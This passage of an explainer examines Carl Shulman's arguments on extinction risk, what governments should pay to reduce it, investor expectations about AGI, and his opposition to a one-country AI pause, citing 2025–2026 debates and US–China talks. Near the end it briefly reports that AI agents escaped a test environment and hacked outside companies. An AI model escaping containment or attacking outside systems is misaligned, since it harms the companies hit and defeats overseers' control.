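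Grilo's point about choosing projects is persuasive, and Shulman largely accepts it in practice, giving nuclear work very little weight next to AI. The 10<sup>-8</sup> figure is much harder to defend, because it requires more certainty about politics after a devastating nuclear war than most people could have. In the same thread, Grilo put the annual chance of nuclear war at around 1%, which is about 63% over a century. If only one such war in a hundred wrecked the NATO countries, the total risk would stay below 10<sup>-8</sup> only if that war raised the chance of lock-in by less than 1 in 600,000.

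Other readers made a similar complaint about the extinction estimate. One pointed out that even a 10% chance that the true risk is above 1 in 100,000 makes the average at least 1 in a million, about 170,000 times Grilo's figure. Grilo answered that the estimate already allowed for unknown dangers, because it included a one-in-a-million chance of extinction if food production fell too low. But Grilo had derived this number from the typical lifespan of a mammal species, about a million years, and another reader pointed out that this is the lifespan of species in general, not of starving ones. Shulman's own limit of 0.1% does not depend on such a precise estimate.

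### What a government should pay

Shulman's interview with Wiblin and Harris came with a simple cost-benefit calculation that counts only people alive today. Some American agencies will spend about $4 million to prevent one expected death, a sum called the *value of a statistical life*. Multiplying this by about 330 million Americans gives roughly $1,300 trillion. A 0.1 percentage point reduction in the chance that they all die is therefore worth about $1.3 trillion.

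The $1,300 trillion is many times what the country owns, so nobody could actually pay it. The calculation makes more sense for one person. A government that values a life at $4 million should pay $4,000 to reduce one citizen's chance of death by 1 in 1,000. Doing this for 330 million people costs $1.3 trillion.

This works only if there is enough risk to reduce. If Shulman is right about supervolcanoes, eliminating the danger from them would reduce total extinction risk by less than 0.01 points. Eliminating the risk of direct extinction from nuclear war would reduce it by less than 0.1 points, although preventing a war would also save people in all the cases where humanity survives. Of the three risks in the table, only AI is large enough to allow a 0.1-point cut in extinction risk, provided that a good part of the 10% consists of outcomes in which people die.

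Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley developed the argument in "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", a chapter they first circulated in 2023. They estimated that a set of measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and reduce existential risk by at least 0.1 percentage points over a decade. With each life valued at $4 million, the benefit to Americans alone would be more than three times the cost.

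The chapter also gives a political reason to prefer ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If all future generations count in full, governments should reduce existential risk even if people alive now must make extreme sacrifices, and no democracy could accept that. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would already justify governments spending much more than they do now, and the two writers think it would reduce risk almost as much as counting future generations in full. They would add whatever citizens are willing to pay for the sake of the distant future, probably a modest amount. In a later comment, Shulman cited the chapter while arguing that most people have reason to oppose giving absolute power to any form of utilitarianism, because most forms would call for outcomes ruinous to almost everyone alive now.

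Readers on the EA Forum objected that the calculation fails for smaller or poorer countries. A country of 5 million people that valued preventing a death at the same $4 million would gain only $20 billion from the 0.1-point reduction, so it could not justify a $400 billion programme by itself. If it could afford only $400,000 to prevent a death, the benefit would fall to $2 billion. The objection is correct, but the programme can still be worthwhile. A small country can justify a small contribution if it buys a proportionate share of the reduction, and the United States could justify the full cost without help. The weakest part of the case is the 0.1-point estimate, which is a judgement about untested measures.

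### What investors expected

Financial markets might be a better guide than surveys to how soon AGI will arrive, because investors lose money when they are wrong. The economist Basil Halperin and two co-authors used this idea in a January 2023 post on the EA Forum. If people expected AGI to make them much richer or kill them soon, they would save less and borrow more, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Long-term real rates were low, so the post concluded that investors did not expect AGI in the next few decades.

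Shulman thought interest rates were the wrong place to look for evidence that investors expect AGI. If real rates rise by one percentage point, the price of a 30-year bond falls by about a fifth, so someone who bets against the bond makes a moderate profit. Shares in an AI chip maker can rise many times over. An investor who expects AGI will therefore buy the shares first, although Shulman said these investors also liked cheap 30-year mortgages. He added that investors who foresaw larger AI sales had already made a lot of money from Nvidia, DeepMind and OpenAI.

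He also thought there were too few of these investors to set prices. If people with a combined $1 trillion expected AGI soon and tried to buy semiconductor, cloud-computing and AI companies, Shulman argued, they could buy only a small fraction of those industries at current prices, and a larger group of investors would gladly sell to them at much higher prices. From talking to investors and reading their statements, he judged that most of the money in AI shares, and a far larger share of the money in bonds, belonged to people who did not expect explosive progress.

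Halperin replied that share prices are a poor guide to when AGI will come, because AGI could make shares rise or fall and the effect is noisy. He also argued that prices can move without much trading if investors learn something and all revise what they will pay. Otherwise, he said, Shulman's argument would imply that new information never moves any market. Finally, he argued that government bond markets are enormous and lack the betting caps of small political prediction markets, so easy profits should be rare.

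Shulman answered that he was not denying that information can move prices. This seems right, since his claim was that most investors had not accepted this particular information. The two men agreed that markets did not expect AGI soon, but disagreed about whether that should change anyone else's mind. How strongly low rates count against early AGI depends on how carefully investors have researched the question. Shulman found when he talked to investors that most had hardly considered it, which would make low rates weak evidence.

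Another forum user, Jakob, had argued that people can't tell from interest rates whether AGI is near if it will bring either extinction or explosive growth that everyone shares, because savings would be of little use in either case. Shulman objected that people can still bet on early AGI. AI shares can rise for years before AGI arrives, even if it ends up killing or expropriating every investor. Property might also survive. For example, governments trying to build AGI would want investors to supply computing power, so they would have reason to make credible promises to pay them afterwards. Jakob agreed. He said he had accepted the earlier post's narrow assumptions only to show that its conclusion did not follow, and he thought a realistic forecast should include futures in which savings still matter.

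Share prices have since supported Shulman. Nvidia was worth about $400 billion in January 2023 and passed $5 trillion in October 2025, so investors who expected rapid growth in AI sales were right and the average investor was too cautious. But forecasting rapid progress doesn't guarantee a profit, as the losses of the fund that later hired Shulman show. The rise in Nvidia's share price is also much better evidence about demand for chips than about when AGI will arrive.

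### Computing power and brains

Mark Xu argued in a 2021 post based on interviews with Shulman that the growth of computing power makes it unlikely that AGI will take centuries. Robin Hanson had asked AI researchers how far their fields had moved towards human-level ability in the past 20 years. Typical answers were 5% to 10%, which suggests that getting all the way there takes two to four centuries. But computing power grew very fast during those 20 years. If it doubled every two years for two centuries, it would grow about 10<sup>30</sup>-fold, and it's hard to believe that matching a human brain requires that much more than researchers already had. Hanson's method would be more reliable if progress depended mainly on the number of years researchers worked. Growth in computing power could also slow down, which would delay AGI even if Shulman is right about how much computing power it needs.

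In his written discussion with Yudkowsky that year, Shulman argued that the benefit of intelligence depends on what an animal can do with it. He was responding to the point that elephants and some whales have bigger brains than people, which seems to be evidence against the idea that larger systems become generally intelligent. Among people, intelligence predicts success much better in science or medicine than in simple manual work. An animal without hands that eats grass or plankton probably gains even less from intelligence, so natural selection is less likely to favor the extra energy use it requires. This explains why big animals did not develop human abilities, but it does not show that a bigger AI system will.

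Shulman also pointed to old problems that were no longer obstacles, such as the frame problem, the difficulty of getting a machine to recognise which facts an action leaves unchanged. When a forum user raised it as a barrier, Shulman replied that AI systems now "routinely solved" the kind of examples people had used to illustrate it in the twentieth century. The user conceded that the objection might be mistaken.

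## Why does he oppose a pause by one country alone?

Shulman wants governments to be able to stop AI companies from racing recklessly, and he sees a case for a binding international agreement to slow down. But he objects to the United States slowing down without one. His objection rests on a view about competition that he had set out earlier in reply to an economics paper.

### A world with one decision-maker

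Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later hired Shulman at his hedge fund, argued in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) that existential risk first rises and then falls as a society gets richer. A poor society accepts dangerous technologies to increase its consumption, but as it gets richer, it gains less from extra consumption and spends more on safety. Humanity may now be in a "time of perils", able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to be willing to spend much on protection. If so, faster growth might get it through the danger sooner.

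Shulman replied on the forum that the paper treats safety policy as a choice the whole world makes together, and he called this "assuming away approximately all of the problem". He argued that a world that chose collectively would spend nothing on nuclear war, so it would have no nuclear arsenals. After SARS, it would have paid for enough disease surveillance, protective equipment and research to stop COVID-19 at the start. It would also spend far more on AI safety.

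None of this happens in the real world, he argued, because whoever pays for safety gets only a small part of the benefit. Even the largest country is a small fraction of humanity, and politicians care more about their own careers than about national outcomes. Rivalry adds to the problem, because a country that fears conquest will build dangerous weapons however rich it is, so growth alone won't necessarily reduce the risk.

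This is a strong objection to using the model as a forecast, though the model can still describe what a coordinated world would do. But Shulman's own figures suggest that countries neglect safety only partly because each gets a small share of the benefit. He and Thornley estimate that the United States could justify paying the full cost of a large safety programme on its own. If they are right, its failure to fund the programme must come from politicians' incentives, rivalry or doubts about the estimate.

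### What each developer gains by being ahead

Shulman applied the same reasoning to AI companies in May 2025, in a comment on Nate Sharpe's *What if we just…didn’t build AGI?* (2025), an EA Forum post arguing against building AGI until people are much more confident that it is safe. Sharpe wrote that everyone might privately think the race is madness, but nobody wants to urge caution while others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett disputed this using a model by the economist Chad Jones, evidently the one in Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023).

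As Barnett described it, a planner in this model speeds up AI research until the gain from faster growth no longer outweighs the added chance of extinction. He argued that AI companies face a similar choice. Extinction would kill their founders and engineers along with everyone else, while higher incomes and new medicines would benefit people far beyond the winning company. A self-interested developer should therefore choose roughly the pace that suits everyone. On this view, the companies go fast because they think the risk is lower, or the benefits greater, than their critics do.

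The planner in Jones's model has no rivals, so the model can't show whether rivals would race. Shulman had found the same gap in Aschenbrenner's paper. In reply to Barnett, he said that a developer also gains from being ahead of its competitors. A company whose models are a few months behind may lose money on them while its competitors earn 50% margins. Some leaders also fear what others would do with AGI. Elon Musk helped found and fund OpenAI partly because he feared Google's leadership would control AGI.

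Developers can reason that if AI kills everyone, they will die no matter who built it, so each counts only the risk it adds to what its rivals are already creating. As several developers reason this way, the total risk rises, and the next addition looks small by comparison. The developers who worry least make this worse because they raise the total even without pressure from others.

In an example with invented numbers, five equal developers can each take a shortcut that adds 1 percentage point to the risk of catastrophe. If the others hold back, the shortcut also adds 10 points to that developer's chance of winning. In the table, survival is worth 1 to each developer.

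| | Winning is worth 20% of survival | Winning is worth 5% of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a better chance of winning | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Loss from the added risk | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Result for a developer that takes the shortcut alone | +0.01 | −0.005 |
| Result for each developer if all five take it | −0.05 | −0.05 |

In the first case every developer takes the shortcut, so their advantages cancel out and they are left with 5 points of extra risk. None of them wants to stop alone, because that would remove only 1 point of risk and lower its own chance of winning by 10 points. They would all gain from an agreement to stop. In the second case nobody takes the shortcut. A developer gains from taking it only if winning is worth more than 10% as much as survival.

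Barnett came close to replying that the prize is small. He thought Musk was unusual, and that executives like Google's Sundar Pichai and Microsoft's Satya Nadella want ordinary profits and market share, which would not justify a much higher chance of their own deaths. Shulman agreed that most heads of the largest technology companies think purely about business, but added that they don't believe in AGI at all. This weakens Barnett's point, because someone who thinks the shortcut adds only 0.1 points of risk would take it even for the smaller prize.

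Barnett then conceded that being slightly ahead can make the difference between bankruptcy and enormous profits, and that progress would probably be slower without competition. He still doubted that the effect was big enough to make the current pace much too fast. He said other forces push the opposite way, because politicians who slow AI with export controls, tariffs or regulation get the credit, while the harm falls on the whole world.

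Part of the remaining disagreement is about timing. Shulman puts the chance of disastrous outcomes above 10%, but he does not want a permanent ban and thinks most companies and governments would not want one either. He thinks most company leaders who expect to build AGI would like to take a year or two for safety testing and engineering when they are close to building it, if no competitors were close behind. Barnett was defending the pace of 2025. Both could be right if that pace was reasonable but progress will be too fast just before AGI.

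Barnett also argued that if AI companies really wanted everyone to slow down, they would lobby for it internationally while racing in the meantime, and he knew of no such lobbying. Something like it appeared in July 2026. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it.

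The signatories describe their situation much as Shulman does. The letter is weaker evidence that the companies want to go slower, because it asks for preparation rather than a slowdown. Fortune (2026) called its language "notably careful and slightly vague", and only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed it. Still, Barnett can no longer say that there is no such lobbying.

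Competition does not prevent every unilateral pause. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. In *An easy coordination problem?* (2026), Katja Grace questions whether coordination is as hard as people assume. She grants that an ordinary person faces obstacles, but points out that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race themselves call AI a huge and imminent risk. Shulman's account explains why each of them might keep going, but it gives less reason to think that so few people couldn't reach an agreement.

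### Saving the lead for later

Sharpe's post listed several of Shulman's reasons for doubting an early pause: a pause does more good the closer AGI is, a failed one makes the next harder to get, it has to be nearly universal, and other policies would achieve more with less political difficulty. Sharpe objected to the first reason, arguing that a later pause would have to overcome more momentum and would be easier for a defector to break. Shulman replied that the list left out his most important argument, which is about how close the race between countries will be when AGI arrives.

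Suppose American developers are twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. When AGI is near, they could stop for most of a year to work on alignment without falling behind. If they stop for six months now while China carries on, they could stop for only six months later, when the time matters more. Shulman concluded that a US slowdown without an agreement strong enough to hold would make a catastrophe more likely.

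He compared a pause by one country alone to one side giving up its nuclear weapons. He strongly supports international agreements to reduce arsenals, but would oppose NATO destroying all its nuclear weapons at once. Russia and China could then extort concessions from NATO countries, and a nuclear war between the remaining nuclear states would still be possible. He said smaller cuts made in good faith can be excellent if they leave a deterrent, which doesn't take many weapons, but giving up the lead in AI would be a much bigger sacrifice than such cuts.

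The comparison is weak because a deterrent protects a country just by existing, whereas a lead in AI makes the world safer only if the leader eventually uses it for safety. A government that has refused to slow down for fear of China may refuse again when AGI is close and the fear is greater. Mowshowitz, writing about the 2026 letter, did not expect that developers would often be willing to "burn the lead" completely. If he is right, an early pause would give up less safety than Shulman's argument suggests.

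A forum user called Larks described three ways in which a pause by one country might not tighten the race:

- The other country gets so far ahead that it has more time for safety than anyone had before.
- The other country has less reason to hurry, so it pauses too.
- The other country slows down because it had been copying the leader's models and smuggling its chips.

Larks also suggested imagining that China had credibly paused alone, and asking how many of the benefits would also follow from an American pause.

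Shulman said he was talking about what to expect on average, and that the first two outcomes were possible but less likely. He saw some truth in the third, but thought the gap would still close and that most of the slowing would come early, when it does less good. In the example above, if China slowed to half speed during the American pause, the lead would shrink by three months instead of six.

These answers are reasonable, and they also deal with much of the test about China. A pause widens the gap if the country pausing is behind and narrows it if that country is ahead. The first scenario is harder to dismiss on grounds of time alone, because a long enough American pause could give China a comfortable lead. To object to that, Shulman also has to rely on his worry about who would control AGI, which he raised in the thread on nuclear war, where he feared that one dictator's values might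 become permanent.

### Asking for a pause now

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, argued in the same thread that "Pause NOW" is the clearest demand. She said that what is politically realistic depends partly on what the public says it wants, so campaigners who call a moratorium unrealistic make it less likely. She thought trying to time a pause perfectly was the unrealistic plan.

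Shulman replied that campaigners should then demand a full international agreement, not an American pause that lasts until rivals have caught up. He thought a deal including all five permanent members of the UN Security Council was possible, but also found it extremely plausible that no deal would be reached. He therefore argued that campaigners should be wary of intermediate goals that make a deal only slightly more likely but make things much worse without one.

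Whether a pause reduces the risk of catastrophe depends heavily on the numbers. Suppose the chance of a deal is 20%, and a deal would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The overall risk is then 18%. If an early American pause raises the chance of a deal to 25%, but the tighter race raises the risk without a deal to 22%, the overall risk rises to 19%. With the other numbers unchanged, the pause reduces the overall risk only if it raises the chance of a deal above one in three.

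Elmore disputed that a unilateral pause would make things worse. When another participant pointed out that PauseAI's website urged individual countries to act right away, she said that every developer has a moral duty not to advance dangerous capabilities, whatever the others do. She personally thought an American pause would slow the whole world, because competitors would have no frontier research to imitate and would take longer to make the discoveries themselves. This is Larks's third scenario with a bigger effect. If China depended so heavily on American research that it almost stopped too, the lead would hardly shrink. Shulman's conclusion therefore depends on how much Chinese developers can do alone.

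### Which pauses does he oppose?

On another EA Forum thread, Elmore objected that people were misrepresenting Shulman as an opponent of all pauses. She said he had messaged her to explain that he meant unilateral pauses, which her organisation does not advocate. A user called Denkenberger replied by quoting an interview with Shulman, apparently from the months after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. In it, Shulman said that any willingness to pause would be "much more impactful later on" and that an early voluntary pause might use up the chance of a later one. He also put an early pause far down his list of requests to policymakers, below intense work on alignment and giving governments the ability to supervise companies.

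Shulman opposes a pause by one country alone, but he said in an interview published by 80,000 Hours that he might take a different view of a binding agreement that all the great powers supported. The 80,000 Hours summary of the interview says that he doesn't support companies pausing voluntarily but sees a stronger case for binding international controls closer to "crunch time".

Denkenberger extended the argument about timing, saying that society may get only one pause and would waste it by pausing before AI has made AI research ten times faster. At that speed, a one-month pause would hold back as much progress as a ten-month pause now. He suggested that campaigners could ask for a pause that starts when AI crosses some agreed threshold. Elmore called the idea of a single chance "asinine". She expected a pause to become more popular as people got used to the idea, and said that people have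 to start asking now to get one at any date.

The 2023 letter requesting a pause failed, yet three years later more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a milder request. This supports Elmore's view of early requests, but it provides little evidence about Shulman's worry over an early pause, because no country has yet tried one and been disappointed by the result.

### Two open letters and government monitoring

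Two public appeals in 2023 made different demands. In March, the pause letter called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Shulman later said that the letter was global in name but in practice applied only to the leading American company. Even if that company had complied, China would have kept developing its chip industry and catching up in algorithms. In May, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

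In a comment from about that time, Shulman said he had changed his mind a little, mainly because AI experts and some companies were willing to sign the second appeal. He understood them to support very fast progress, along with watching for better evidence of danger and being able to control things later. He still did not expect public fear to hold back AGI as it had nuclear power.

His reasoning suggests why governments would find the extinction statement easier to act on than the pause letter. A ban makes a country give up economic and military gains immediately, on evidence that many of its leaders doubt. Monitoring costs little, and it gives a government information it wants anyway, for example about bioterrorism. In the interview, Shulman was enthusiastic about Biden's order because it made companies report on the training of powerful new models and so let the government step in later.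 But governments can also drop monitoring easily, as happened when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### The American lead and the talks with China in late 2026

In May 2025 Shulman assumed that the United States was ahead by "a meaningful margin". He didn't say how large the margin was, and he noted in the same thread that Chinese developers had already partly caught up in algorithms.

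His conclusion depends on the size of the lead. If it is only six months, a six-month American pause could use up all of it. But a lead that short would also be much less valuable for safety, because it couldn't provide the year or two of testing that Shulman thinks developers would want, even if they spent all of it at the best moment. His position would then depend more on an agreement with China and less on staying ahead.

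Events in the United States support his claim that governments can restrain their own companies. Fortune reports that in 2026 the Trump administration's export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and that the administration made OpenAI delay the full release of another. These measures restricted who could use the models but did not stop the companies from developing new ones, which a pause would have to do.

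Progress with China has been slower. At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel to communicate about AI incidents, according to official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the summit produced nothing binding and that Trump intended to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is". In November, the two leaders agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither government explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

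None of this limits how fast either country develops AI, so it falls well short of the agreement Shulman wants before the United States slows down. The incident channel could still be a useful start. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their nuclear hotline in 1963 and signed their first treaty limiting strategic weapons nine years later, though a similar delay may be far too long if AGI arrives soon.
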